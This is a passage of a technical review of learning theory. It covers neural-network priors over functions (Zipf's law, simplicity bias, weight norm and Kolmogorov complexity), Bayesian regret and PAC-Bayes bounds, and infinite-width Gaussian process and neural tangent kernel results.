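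Mingard and colleagues varied the prior of tanh networks while keeping the architecture fixed. When the standard deviation of the weights was 8 instead of 1, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This preference for simplicity was still too weak, because complex functions are so numerous. If a falls from 1 to 0.8, the total probability of all functions with complexity K grows like 2^(0.2K), so functions of complexity 120 are together about a million times as probable as those of complexity 20.

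The researchers used a variant of SGD to train both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. On simple target functions, the network with small initial weights did much better. On very complex targets both did badly, because a preference for simplicity doesn't help there. In a further test with 100 training inputs, all the solutions that the network with large weights found in 10,000 attempts had a complexity of about 70 or more, while those found by the network with small weights had a complexity of about 70 or less. Larger initial weights and greater depth also raised the test error of tanh networks on the image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs).

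These results are good evidence that the prior affects generalization, because the architecture and the data stayed the same. But each trained network computes one function, while a Bayesian mixture averages over many, and the difference can be large. Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), considers the infinitely wide version of a chaotic network on MNIST. A single function drawn from its posterior misclassifies 41% of the test images on average, while the posterior mean misclassifies 10%. So a prior that is bad for a learner that picks one function may be tolerable for the mixture.

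### What a flatter ranking costs

The thesis reports Zipf's law for fully connected, convolutional, residual and graph networks, with lists of 20 or 100 inputs from several data sets. The exponent has a direct meaning in terms of regret. Suppose that P(f) is proportional to r^(−α), with m inputs and therefore 2^m possible functions. The probabilities have to sum to one, so if α is below 1, the top-ranked function gets only about

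(1 − α) · 2^(−(1−α)m).

After all m inputs, only the correct function f remains, so the mixture's total log loss is exactly log(1/P(f)). Even for the function with the highest prior probability, this loss is about (1 − α)m bits. At α = ½ that is half a bit per input, however large m is. At α = 1 the total is only log₂(m ln 2) bits, or about 13 bits for 10,000 inputs.

Mingard proves that for α below 1, a function drawn from the posterior keeps a positive test error as the number of inputs grows, even if the ranking orders functions by their similarity to the truth. When α = ½ and the learner trains on half of the inputs, the formula gives an error of at least 29%. For α above 1, the prior is so concentrated that a learner that allows for label errors underfits many targets. The thesis shows that the Solomonoff prior is close to α = 1, with probabilities that follow Zipf's law up to a factor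 that grows slowly with complexity.

Zipf's law also lets us roughly estimate how many bits a realistic task requires. For 10,000 MNIST images sorted into two classes, Mingard estimates that the correct labelling has rank 2²⁷⁸ out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Under Zipf's law, this corresponds to about 290 bits, or 0.03 bits per image. That would be an excellent bound, but Mingard inferred the rank from the network's test error by assuming that a theoretical bound was tight, so it is not an independent measurement of the prior.

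### Which kind of simplicity?

Zipf's law describes how fast the probabilities fall, but not which functions are most probable. The thesis finds that different architectures rank functions differently while following the same law. It also gives an example of a prior that approximately follows Zipf's law and favours simple strings such as all zeros, but can't learn how labels depend on inputs. In very deep networks, the correlation between outputs tends to become the same for every pair of inputs. If that correlation is ½, the prior on yes-or-no labels is exactly the one behind Laplace's rule for coins, so the learner predicts each label from the number of ones so far and ignores the input.

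The choice of complexity measure also matters. Parity, the function that outputs whether the number of ones in the input is odd, has a very short program and a much lower Lempel–Ziv complexity than a random function. But it is the most complex function of all when complexity is measured by the shortest formula that joins "and" clauses with "or", such as "bit 1 is on and bit 4 is off, or bit 2 is on". For seven bits, parity's shortest formula of this kind has 448 conditions.

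Mingard analyses a network that computes such formulas using weights of −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden neuron checks one clause, and the output neuron computes whether any clause holds, or the negation of that. A clause does not depend on a bit whose first-layer weight is zero, so the number of non-zero weights in that layer is the number of conditions in the formula. Random weights generally favour short formulas, but two functions of seven bits show why this is not always so.

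- Copying the first bit takes a formula with a single condition. In a network of 64 hidden neurons, nearly every random weight setting that computes this function has the first bit in all 64 clauses, with the same sign. The probability of that is about (1/3)⁶⁴, or 3 × 10⁻³¹.
- Answering yes only when all seven bits are on takes seven conditions. Random weights can produce this function by negating a formula that holds for every other input, so only one input has to escape all the clauses. This is far more likely.

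For n bits, Mingard proves that log(1/P(f)) grows in proportion to 2ⁿ for the copying function, but no faster than (4/3)ⁿ for a function that returns true on a single input. The copying function has the shorter formula but the smaller prior, so formula length only partly predicts this network's prior, even though the network is built from formulas.

Mingard concludes that no single ranking of functions by complexity holds for all learning systems, and treats the computable measures as proxies. One could define a function's complexity as the logarithm of its rank under the weight prior, which would fit perfectly but only restate the prior. We can define the weight prior without looking at the trained network, as required, but the experiments don't provide a separate, short description of it that would let us calculate the prior probability of a function we care about.

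### Randomly initialized transformers

For transformers, the most informative measure so far is sensitivity, the number of input bits that would each change the output if flipped, averaged over all inputs. With seven bits, sensitivity is 0 for a constant function, 0.11 for the function that detects seven ones, 1 for copying a bit, 3.5 on average for a random function, and 7 for parity. The all-ones function ranks below the copying function in sensitivity, and the random formula network ranks them in the same order.

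Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, found that transformers with random weights tend to compute functions of low sensitivity. This tendency was weaker in LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. They repeated the comparison with other complexity measures and other ways of drawing the initial weights. When they trained models to classify reviews as positive or negative, the sensitivity of the learned functions increased during training. Both kinds of model could also fit data sets with random labels, so the tendency toward low sensitivity isn't a limit on what they can compute.

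The thesis's main transformer experiment randomized only the last layer of RoBERTa, a language model already trained on text. The resulting Zipf's law therefore describes a prior that contains much knowledge about language. Another experiment randomized the whole network and gave similar results.

These experiments provide little evidence about language models because they concern yes-or-no answers on small sets of inputs, whereas a language model assigns probabilities to tens of thousands of tokens after any text. Low sensitivity is also a weak requirement, since a predictor that ignores the text has zero sensitivity. Random sampling can't show how much prior probability falls on good predictors of text, because it only finds functions whose prior probability is at least about 2^-27.

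### Small weights and short programs

A Gaussian prior gives a weight setting θ a density proportional to exp(−‖θ‖²/2σ²), where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and σ is the prior standard deviation of each weight. Smaller weights therefore have a higher density. Weight decay, a standard part of training, also favors small weights by shrinking them a little at each step. If networks with small weights could only compute simple functions, this preference for small weights would explain a preference for simple functions.

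The connection is exact in the formula network, because the smallest number of non-zero first-layer weights that can express a function equals the length of the function's shortest formula. Mingard shows that weight decay in this network multiplies a function's posterior weight by approximately e^(−λL), where L is that length and λ is the strength of the decay. With this factor, a sampling algorithm learned the copying function perfectly from 64 examples, even though that function has a tiny probability under random weights.

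Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a much broader result for looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers again and again. The weights are multiples of a fixed step δ up to a fixed maximum, and the context grows by one position per loop, so that the network can imitate any computer. For functions f that a program can compute on every input, the theorem says that

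min ‖θ‖² / δ² ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where the minimum is over all networks that compute f, and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. The same holds for other norms, since with a fixed step size the minimum mainly counts non-zero weights.

The first half of the proof turns a network with k non-zero weights into a program that lists the position and value of each one. A position takes about log₂ k bits and a value takes only a few, so the program has roughly k log₂ k bits. The second half turns a program into a network by storing the program's bits in the positions of the non-zero entries of a large, mostly zero matrix, and adding a small circuit that reads the matrix and runs the program. The position of each non-zero weight then stores about log₂ K(f) bits. By the leading term of the formula, a program of a million bits needs around 50,000 non-zero weights.

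*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) relates weights to circuits in ResNets, networks in which each layer adds a correction to its input. It measures the complexity of a real-valued function by how fast the smallest circuit has to grow as the permitted error ε shrinks. It considers functions whose circuits may grow like ε^(−γ) with γ above 2, which is faster than the number of samples that random averaging needs for the same accuracy. For these functions, upper and lower bounds relate circuit size to a weighted sum of the absolute values of the weights. A network that fits the data with the smallest such sum gives a circuit whose size is within a power of 2 of the minimum. If that means the square of the minimum, the circuit could have a million nodes when a thousand would be enough. Ebtekar and colleagues add that it is unclear whether practical training methods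 minimize this sum.

Both theorems concern the smallest weights that can compute a function, but the weight prior depends on the volume of weights that compute it. Random weights are almost never small, because there is hardly any volume near zero, even though the density is highest there. For example, if a network has a million weights with a standard deviation of 1, the sum of their squares is a million, give or take about 1,400.

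Musat proves a version of this difficulty for looped transformers of growing size with independent random weights. If the expected number of non-zero weights goes to infinity, the probability of drawing a small-norm network goes to zero. If the expected number stays finite, almost no network ever produces output. Musat leaves open whether a distribution of the first kind still gives a sensible prior over programs, so the theorem does not show that random weights approximate the Solomonoff prior.

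Penalizing the norm at a constant rate doesn't give a proper prior over functions either. About 2^K functions have complexity near K, but the penalty grows only like K/log K, so the total prior mass is infinite. We can fix this by also counting the bits needed to encode the positions of the non-zero weights. If a network with k non-zero weights has a code length of k log₂ k bits plus a constant number of bits per weight, the total is finite, and the Bayesian mixture's regret against any such network is at most that code length. This prior is natural for looped transformers in that we can state it briefly, but it comes from a code for sparse networks, not from the way anyone initializes them.

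## Regret bounds for exact Bayesian learning over weights

We can bound regret using the prior probability of a region of weight settings that compute nearly the same function. As with the coin of unknown bias, this region has positive probability even though any single setting of real-valued weights has probability zero. Bushnaq applies this argument to neural networks without assuming anything about where the inputs come from.

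### The volume bound

Take a network with D weights, and write w for the whole list. For an input x, the network gives each label y, which is 0 or 1, a probability f(y | x, w). The prior is uniform over a cube, so each weight is equally likely to lie anywhere in a fixed range. Now choose any reference setting w* and any tolerance ε. Let V(w*, ε) be the fraction of the cube in which, at every possible input, the base-2 log probabilities of both labels are within ε of those under w*. After N examples, the total log losses in bits satisfy

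L(mixture) ≤ L(w*) + Nε + log₂( 1 / V(w*, ε) ).

The proof has four steps.

1. Given the inputs, the mixture's probability for all N labels is the average over the cube of f(y₁ | x₁, w) · … · f(y_N | x_N, w).
2. No setting contributes a negative amount to this average, so dropping everything outside the region can only lower it.
3. Inside the region, each factor is at least 2^(−ε) times the corresponding factor for w*, so the product is at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w* gives to all the labels.
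4. The region fills a fraction V of the cube. The mixture's probability is therefore at least V · 2^(−Nε) times that of w*, and taking minus the logarithm gives the bound.

Bushnaq states the result for the expected loss when a probabilistic program generates the labels, but the four steps work for any sequence of labels. They also work for inputs in any order and from any source, because the definition of the region covers every input. With a Gaussian prior, V becomes the prior probability of the region and nothing else changes.

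Suppose the learner first sees animals photographed outdoors and then animals photographed indoors. If some weight setting w* classifies both kinds of picture well, the mixture's total loss over both is not much larger than that of w*. But the bound does not limit when the loss occurs. If many settings that fit the outdoor pictures disagree about indoor ones, most of the regret can come just after the change. A regret bound of a million bits allows a million predictions in a row that are each one bit worse than those of w*.

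This generality requires closeness at every input. In logistic regression, where the log-odds of the label are w · x, any change to w changes the log-odds by a large amount at some sufficiently large x. If inputs can be arbitrarily large, the region has no volume and the bound is infinite. Bushnaq therefore suggests leaving out inputs that the learner will never receive, such as images above a certain brightness. This can only enlarge the region.

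### A million weights

Suppose a network has a million weights, and it keeps the predictions of w* only as long as each weight stays within an interval covering 1/256 of its range. Each weight must then be correct to 8 bits, so the region that keeps these predictions has a volume of 2^(−8,000,000), and the regret bound is 8 million bits. Over 100 million examples, that is 0.08 bits per example.

Now suppose nine tenths of the weights can take any values, in any combination, without moving the predictions outside the tolerance. Only the other 100,000 weights still need 8 bits each, so the total falls to 800,000 bits, or 0.008 bits per example. In both cases, a tolerance of 0.001 bits adds another 0.001 bits per example.

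The difference is larger when data are scarce. A learner that gives both labels a probability of ½ has a loss of one bit per example. Even if w* predicts perfectly, the bound improves on this only after 8 million examples for the first network and 800,000 for the second.

Symmetries of the network lower the regret bound much less. If the million weights connect 1,000 inputs to 1,000 hidden neurons, reordering the neurons gives 1,000! copies of the region, or about 2^8,530. Including all the copies in V lowers the bound by only about 8,530 bits out of 8 million.

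As with the coin, the best tolerance balances the two terms. If V shrinks like ε^λ for some λ, the sum of the terms is smallest at ε = λ/(N ln 2), and the regret then grows like λ log₂ N. Bushnaq leaves open whether V(w*, ε) follows such a power law in real networks. There is a theorem for a less demanding notion of closeness.

### Independent data and the learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory assumes that all inputs are drawn independently from one distribution. A setting of the weights counts as close if its expected excess loss on that distribution is below ε, even if it is badly wrong on rare inputs. Under some technical conditions, the prior volume of the close settings shrinks like ε^λ as ε goes to zero, up to logarithmic factors, where λ is called the learning coefficient.

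In an ordinary statistical model with D parameters, λ is D/2. The excess loss grows with the square of the distance from the best parameters, so the region where it is below ε has a width of order √ε in each of D directions. For a coin, D is 1 and λ is ½.

Neural networks can have a much smaller coefficient λ, which depends on the function to be learned. For a single neuron with output a · tanh(bx), λ is 1 if the true function has nonzero a and b, because the learner has to get both right. If the true function is zero everywhere, it is enough for either a or b to be zero. The weights that come close to the true function then form a cross around the two axes instead of small patches, which lowers λ to ½.

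If some setting of the weights matches the true source, the Bayesian mixture's expected regret after n examples is about λ ln n nats, where λ is the learning coefficient. The expected excess loss on the next example is about λ/n nats, the amount by which λ ln n grows from one example to the next. With a learning coefficient of 50,000 and 100 million examples, the excess loss is about 0.0005 nats.

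Feder and colleagues get the same rate for networks in which only k directions in weight space matter. They call the prior probability of the region around the true distribution the "weight of the hypothesis"; it is the quantity w(Θ₀) that appeared in the discussion of coins. To estimate it, they use the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to small changes in the weights. If k directions have a substantial effect and the rest almost none, the leading terms of their bound on the total regret are

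(k/2) · (log n + log D).

For a million weights, 100,000 directions that matter and 100 million examples, this is about 23 bits per direction, or 0.023 bits per example. Under further assumptions, including independent observations and a nearly Gaussian posterior, they obtain an excess loss of k/(2n) on a single new example. This agrees with λ/n when λ is k/2. Their proof, like the derivation of singular learning theory's λ log n, requires the true distribution to be among the hypotheses. They sketch how to drop this requirement but leave the details to later work.

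This account also explains why it can help for many settings of the weights to compute the same function. In an ordinary linear model, every function has roughly the same prior probability, so none is especially easy to learn. A stack of linear layers can compute the same functions, but its overall matrix is a product of random matrices. As the number of layers grows, this product has a few large singular values and many tiny ones. The uniform prior over weights therefore favors linear functions that depend mainly on a few directions of the input.

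### From log loss to test error

A bound on total log loss also limits how often a learned function will be wrong on new data. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, prove a version for yes-or-no labels without errors. It belongs to a family called PAC-Bayes bounds, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Let P(S) be the total prior probability of all functions that agree with the n training examples S, and draw one function h from the posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set and 1 − γ over the draw of h, its error rate err(h) on new examples satisfies

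−ln(1 − err(h)) < [ ln(1/P(S)) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ) ] / (n − 1).

P(S) is the marginal likelihood, and ln(1/P(S)) is the mixture's total log loss on the training labels, in nats. The bound on the error rate is therefore roughly the average log loss during learning. Suppose the mixture has a total log loss of 1,000 bits, or 693 nats, over 10,000 examples. With δ and γ both set to 1%, the bound is 6.9%. If the mixture did no better than guessing, its loss would be 10,000 bits and the bound would be 50%.

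Unlike the volume bound, this one requires independent examples. It also limits the error of a single function drawn from the posterior, whereas the regret bounds concern the average prediction. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove that, as the training set grows, the bound is within a constant factor of the best possible one if the error falls as a power of n. When errors are small, the bound is roughly the average error over the first n examples. If the error falls like n^(−α), with α between 0 and 1, this average is about 1/(1 − α) times the latest error. At α = ½, the bound is about twice the true error.

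More than 1,000 experiments tested the bound on 19 architectures and five image data sets. The bound tracked how the error changed with the difficulty of the data, the architecture and the size of the training set, but not with the network's width or the optimizer. It improves on earlier PAC-Bayes bounds partly because it counts functions instead of weights. The earlier bounds often measure only a small neighborhood of the trained weights, so they miss other regions of weights that give the same function.

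The theorem covers nearly all functions in the posterior, but it may not cover trained networks, because gradient descent could favor functions that the posterior rarely produces. If those functions had a total posterior probability of 2^(−10,000), including them would require ln(1/γ) to be at least 6,931 nats, which would make the bound useless with 10,000 examples.

### Networks and time-limited programs

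All these bounds leave one quantity unspecified, the prior probability of the region around a good predictor. The weight prior can serve as a natural prior only if that probability is reasonably large whenever the predictor has a short description.

Bushnaq gives every program of exactly T bits the same prior probability and stops any program that exceeds fixed limits on time and memory. Even with this uniform prior, short programs get more total probability. If a program needs only its first ℓ bits, the other T − ℓ can take any values, so 2^(T−ℓ) of the 2^T programs are copies of it, with a total prior probability of 2^(−ℓ). The mixture's regret against any program within the limits is therefore at most about that program's length. The unread bits play the same role as free weights in a network.

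Running a program on a different computer adds the length of an interpreter to the program and requires more time and memory. Bushnaq asks whether switching from programs to networks, or back, has a similarly small overhead, and proposes two conjectures.

For any reference weights w*, the mixture over time-limited programs has a total loss of at most L(w*) + log₂(1/V(w*, ε)), plus the length of a program that simulates the network, plus N times a small tolerance. Bushnaq guesses that something like this bound holds. A program can begin with A bits that simulate the network and treat the bits after them as weights. A fraction 2^(−A) of all programs begin with those A bits, and about a fraction V of those contain weights that predict like w*. The details depend on how the weights are rounded and on whether the time limit is long enough for the simulation.

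A bound from programs to networks would limit the total loss of the mixture over a network's weights to that of any time-limited program, plus the program's length, a term for building a general-purpose computer inside the network, and N times a small tolerance. This is the direction that would make the weight prior natural. Bushnaq expects the bound to fail for arbitrary architectures, because the definition of a network is loose enough to include a family of polynomials. It might hold for architectures that can imitate a time-limited computer, such as recurrent networks and transformers that write out intermediate steps.

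A proof requires more than the ability to run every program. For a short program to take up a large share of the volume, the weights it does not use must be free to take any value without disturbing the computation. This is hard to arrange in a transformer, where many parts of the network read from and write to the same list of numbers. For example, a large negative bias can keep a ReLU neuron switched off, but sufficiently large incoming weights will switch it on again. In Bushnaq's attempts at a proof, the program's length was always multiplied by a factor greater than one.

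A weaker theorem with such a factor would still be valuable. If the factor were ten, a million-bit program would add ten million bits to the regret bound, or 0.00001 bits per token over a trillion tokens. The bound would also include the bits needed to build the computer, but their number does not depend on the program. No one has yet proved even this weaker theorem for the transformers that companies train.

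### Narrow teachers in wide networks

For fully connected networks, small networks provably count as simple inside large ones. If a narrow teacher network produced the labels, most wide networks whose random weights happen to fit all the training data also predict new labels well. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) describes this as a consequence of the theorem by Buzaglo and colleagues (2024).

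The simplest way of counting the redundant copies of a small network inside a large one gives a looser regret bound as the large network gets wider. In the earlier example with weights of −1, 0 and 1, the bound for a function that needs three neurons was at most 103 bits in a network of 40 neurons. Each additional neuron must have an outgoing weight of zero, which adds log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. With a million hidden neurons, the bound for the same function is about 1.6 million bits.

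Vaintrob and Hänni prove that learning can nevertheless remain possible at infinite width, if the prior has the right scale. Their network has N neurons in each hidden layer and a fixed number of layers. Its output is an average over the neurons of the last hidden layer,

f(x) = (1/N) · Σᵢ αᵢ φ(ζᵢ(x)),

where ζᵢ(x) is the input to neuron i, φ is a bounded activation function, and the αᵢ are random outgoing weights. The more common scaling divides by √N. A very wide network then behaves like a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, and can need more than polynomially many examples to learn functions that small networks compute. With division by N, the random contributions nearly cancel, so the network can produce a sizeable output only if many neurons change together. This makes feature learning necessary. It also means that the prior probability of approximating a given function falls exponentially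 with width, like e^(−sN). The number s is the cost in nats per neuron, which Vaintrob and Hänni call the reduced entropy.

Their theorem concerns functions of d input bits, where d can grow. "Polynomial" here means no larger than some fixed power of d, whereas the number of possible inputs is 2^d. For a fixed number of layers, these four statements are equivalent:

- The infinitely wide network learns the function from polynomially many random examples.
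- A network of some polynomial width does so.
- Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the function with a small average squared error.
- The cost per neuron, s, is polynomial.

One way to show that a small network implies a small s is to copy each of its W neurons many times. Each neuron in the resulting wide network has N incoming weights, but only W averages of them, one for each group of copies, have to be right. The weights can otherwise vary freely, because the copies in a group are nearly identical and random differences between their outgoing connections cancel. In this setting, redundancy solves the problem of interfering weights.

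The argument in the other direction selects polynomially many neurons from the infinite network. It keeps the few directions of neuron activity that the data have shaped and replaces the others with fresh random noise. The resulting small network agrees closely with the infinite one on all 2^d inputs at once. Since there are comparatively few distinguishable small networks, one that fits enough random examples is unlikely to do so by accident.

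This last step is essential because the volume bound fails at infinite width. Each neuron adds s nats, so the total, sN, grows without limit. Vaintrob and Hänni compensate by multiplying the training error by N in the posterior. This is Bayes' rule for a learner that assumes less noise in the data as the network gets wider. The theorem is therefore about squared error on new examples and gives no bound on regret in log loss.

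A network of polynomial width with rounded weights is a circuit of polynomial size, and *A circuit prior in NN-bayes*, which announces a talk by Hänni on this work, describes such networks as having a circuit prior. In the discussion below the announcement, Vaintrob and Hänni add that exact Bayesian learning can learn the parity of 1,000 bits, which gradient descent cannot. The paper itself does not state a theorem about circuits, because its constructions keep track of polynomial size but not depth. A polynomial relation between regret and the number of gates is also loose. If regret grew with the cube of the number of gates, it could reach a billion bits for a function with 1,000 gates.

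In *Generalization and infinite width*, Vaintrob (2026) considers the bounds' dependence on depth their most serious weakness. The bounds are polynomials raised to a power that grows with the number of layers. If each layer contributed a factor of a million, three layers would give 10¹⁸ and ten layers 10⁶⁰. Vaintrob thinks the bounds can be practical for two or three layers but are only of theoretical interest for deep networks. He and Hänni hope to remove this dependence by requiring that small disturbances do not grow from layer to layer. The proof also assumes inputs drawn uniformly from all strings of d bits, which is far from the distribution of text, and it does not cover attention.

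Any claim about a prior's simplicity therefore has to specify the prior's scale. An earlier comment, *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes with sth like solomonoff*, warned that many Bayesian networks probably generalize badly, and gave the Gaussian process limit as a likely example. It also noted that short programs are common among all programs of a given length because the extra bits can go unread, but that it isn't clear whether small circuits are similarly common when drawing uniformly from all circuits up to a given size. The 2026 theorem avoids this problem by comparing wide networks directly with narrow ones.

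### Do the leading terms dominate?

Singular learning theory offers a simpler measure than circuit size, because a single number, λ, gives the growth of regret. In the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, Hänni and Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, disagreed in 2026 about whether λ describes learning at realistic data sizes.

The theory approximates the penalty for a region by λ log n, where λ is the learning coefficient, plus terms that grow more slowly or not at all. With enough data, among functions that fit equally well, the one with the smallest λ has the highest posterior probability. But suppose function A has a learning coefficient 10 lower than function B, while the constant terms favor B by 200 bits. A becomes more probable than B only once 10 log₂ n exceeds 200, which takes about a million examples. If the learner already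 predicts well after 10,000 examples, the learning coefficients have not determined which function it favors at that point.

Hänni guessed that this is usually the case, and that networks typically start to generalize correctly before the supposedly leading terms become larger than the others. He held this view weakly for Bayesian networks in general and strongly for very wide ones. He also doubted that the weight settings that compute a function usually form a small neighborhood around one point, as applications of the theory often assume.

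Murfet objected to calling the theory one about infinite data, because much of its mathematics deals with the difference between the loss on a finite sample and the expected loss, and physicists routinely use similar expansions at finite sizes. He accepted that the lower-order terms might be larger than the leading ones at any given n, but said that only experiments can settle when they are. Hänni replied that one can also work out particular cases theoretically, and that the experiments may not measure the true learning coefficient.

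Two cases support Hänni, at least in part. The networks with seven input bits gave definite yes-or-no answers, so the volume of weight settings that compute a function f stays at P(f) however small the tolerance is. The learning coefficient is therefore zero for every function, and the preference for simple functions comes entirely from the constant term log(1/P(f)). Hänni raised the second case, which is similar, during the dispute. In that case, the learner accepts any output within a fixed distance of the label.

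The formula (k/2)(log n + log D) from Feder and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Its second term is larger than the first whenever the weights outnumber the examples, although an expansion in n would treat it as minor because it does not grow with the data. With a billion weights and a trillion tokens, the second term still accounts for three sevenths of the total. But both terms are proportional to k, so in this formula a function that depends on fewer directions has lower regret at every n. The learning coefficient k/2 can therefore rank functions correctly even where it badly underestimates their regret.

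Bushnaq's regret bound depends on log₂(1/V(w*, ε)), where V(w*, ε) is the actual volume at a chosen tolerance ε. The bound therefore needs no expansion, but someone has to measure the volume. Researchers estimate learning coefficients by running a noisy form of gradient descent around the trained weights, and Bushnaq asks whether the same method could estimate log₂(1/V(w*, ε)) for a real network. This sampler explores only the neighborhood where it starts, so it could miss most of the volume if Hänni is right that the weight settings for one function are spread widely.

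## Infinitely wide shallow networks

Networks with one very wide hidden layer are the clearest solved case. Their weight prior has a closed form, and we can compute the Bayesian mixture with a little linear algebra. Gradient descent draws exact samples from the posterior if it trains only the last layer on squared loss. If it trains all the layers, the result still has a formula but is no longer Bayesian.

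### From random weights to a Gaussian process

Take a network with m hidden ReLU neurons and one output, whose inputs are vectors of length 1 in d dimensions. It computes

f(x) = √(2/m) · Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ · x),

where wⱼ holds the weights into neuron j and vⱼ is the weight out of it. Draw every weight independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The output at x is then a sum of m independent terms with the same distribution, divided by a multiple of √m. By the central limit theorem, such a sum approaches a Gaussian as m grows. The theorem also has a version for vectors, which covers the outputs at any finite set of inputs jointly. In the limit the random function is therefore a Gaussian process, as Radford Neal showed in 1994.

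Its mean is zero, because each vⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive. For the same reason, products of two different neurons average to zero, and only products of a neuron with itself contribute to the kernel. Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, give the result, which goes back to Cho and Saul. If u is the cosine of the angle between two inputs, then

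κ(u) = (1/π) · ( u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²) ).

The kernel is 1 for identical inputs, 0.61 for inputs 60 degrees apart, 0.32 for perpendicular inputs and 0 for opposite ones. These values hold at any width, although the Gaussian shape requires many neurons.

The mixture's predictions follow from the kernel. Suppose the learner has seen the exact values y of a function at n inputs. Let K be the n × n matrix of kernel values between those inputs, and k(x) the list of kernel values between them and a new input x. The posterior for f(x) is Gaussian, with

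mean k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y and variance κ(1) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹k(x).

If the observations have Gaussian noise of variance σ², K + σ²I replaces K. Without noise, a learner that has seen the value 1 at a single input makes a prediction 60 degrees away with mean 0.61 and variance 0.63 (1 − 0.61²). This prior meets the first two requirements for a natural prior because it has a short definition and a program can compute the mixture. The standard method takes time proportional to n³ for n examples, which is feasible for ten thousand examples but not for a trillion.

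### When gradient descent samples the posterior

We now freeze the hidden weights at their random values and train only the outgoing weights vⱼ, using squared loss. The output is linear in these weights, so we can calculate exactly how they change during training.

1. The random starting weights give a function f₀, which is a draw from the prior.
2. Each gradient step changes the weights only along directions that affect the output at some training input. In all other directions the weights keep their random starting values.
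3. When the training error reaches zero, the network computes f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(y − f₀(X)), where f₀(X) lists the starting outputs at the training inputs.
4. Over many random starts, f₀ averages to zero, so the mean of the trained function is k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y. Its variance works out to κ(1) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹k(x).

These are the posterior mean and variance, so each trained network is an exact sample from the posterior. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, identify this as a case of "sample-then-optimize", a method that Matthews and colleagues proposed for Bayesian linear models in 2017. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) shows that sample-then-optimize is equivalent to Matheron's rule, an older statistical technique that turns a joint Gaussian sample into a conditional one.

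When the data are noisy, the training procedure must add fresh Gaussian noise to each training target and penalize the distance of the weights from their starting values, as described in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020). Without these changes, the network fits the noise in the data exactly, as if it were part of the function.

If the true function is drawn from the prior, however, a single posterior sample predicts less accurately on average than the posterior mean, which is the mixture's prediction. In the example above, the posterior mean has an expected squared error of 0.63. A single trained network has twice that, 1.26, because it also deviates randomly from the posterior mean. The average of ten networks has 0.69. Starting the outgoing weights at zero removes this deviation and gives the posterior mean, but then the differences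 between runs can no longer be used to estimate how uncertain the prediction is.

Infinitely many such networks, retrained to convergence after every new observation, would together reproduce the mixture's predictions exactly, so their regret R(n) relative to this Gaussian-process prior would be zero. This is the strongest agreement between gradient descent and Bayesian learning in this field, but it depends on squared loss, infinite width and a hidden layer that stays fixed during training.

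### Training every layer

When gradient descent changes all the weights, the output is no longer linear in them. But in a very wide network each weight needs to move only slightly for the output to change by a normal amount, and for small movements a straight-line approximation is accurate:

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

where θ₀ is the list of starting weights and ∇f is the list of derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. A small gradient step on one example x′ changes the output at x in proportion to ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′). Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, gave this product its name. They proved that as the width goes to infinity, the tangent kernel stops depending on the random draw of the weights and stays constant throughout training. Their proof for training assumes a smoother activation than ReLU, although they expect the result to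 hold without that assumption.

For one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, the limit is

κ_T(u) = κ(u) + (u/π)(π − arccos u).

The first term comes from the outgoing weights and the second from the hidden ones. Each hidden weight barely moves in this limit, but there are so many of them that their joint effect does not vanish. The hidden weights account for half of the tangent kernel at u = 1 and for about a third at 60 degrees. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* leaves out this joint effect when it describes only the last layer's weights as changing noticeably.

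With squared loss, the average trained network predicts k_T(x)ᵀK_T⁻¹y, where k_T and K_T are the earlier list and matrix computed with the tangent kernel κ_T. This is the posterior mean for a Gaussian process with kernel κ_T. The spread of the trained networks differs from that posterior's spread because their starting functions vary according to κ rather than κ_T. The three cases give different answers for a single observation of 1 and a new input 60 degrees away.

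| Method | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior with kernel κ, or training only the last layer | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Training all layers from many random starts | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Exact posterior with kernel κ_T | 0.47 | 1.56 |

Training all layers thus combines the mean of one posterior with a variance that matches neither. Lee and colleagues conclude that the trained networks are not samples from the posterior of any probabilistic model, unless one kernel is a multiple of the other, as in linear networks without bias terms. If the true value were distributed according to the last row of the table, a forecaster who used the variance in the middle row would incur an extra log loss of 0.26 nats on average.

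He and colleagues add the missing randomness by giving each network an extra random function that training can't change, with covariance κ_T − κ. The networks' starting functions then have covariance κ_T, and in the infinite-width limit the trained networks are exact posterior samples for that prior. The extra function takes almost no extra computation. One draws a second set of random weights, sets those of the last layer to zero, and multiplies the result by the derivatives of the network at its starting weights.

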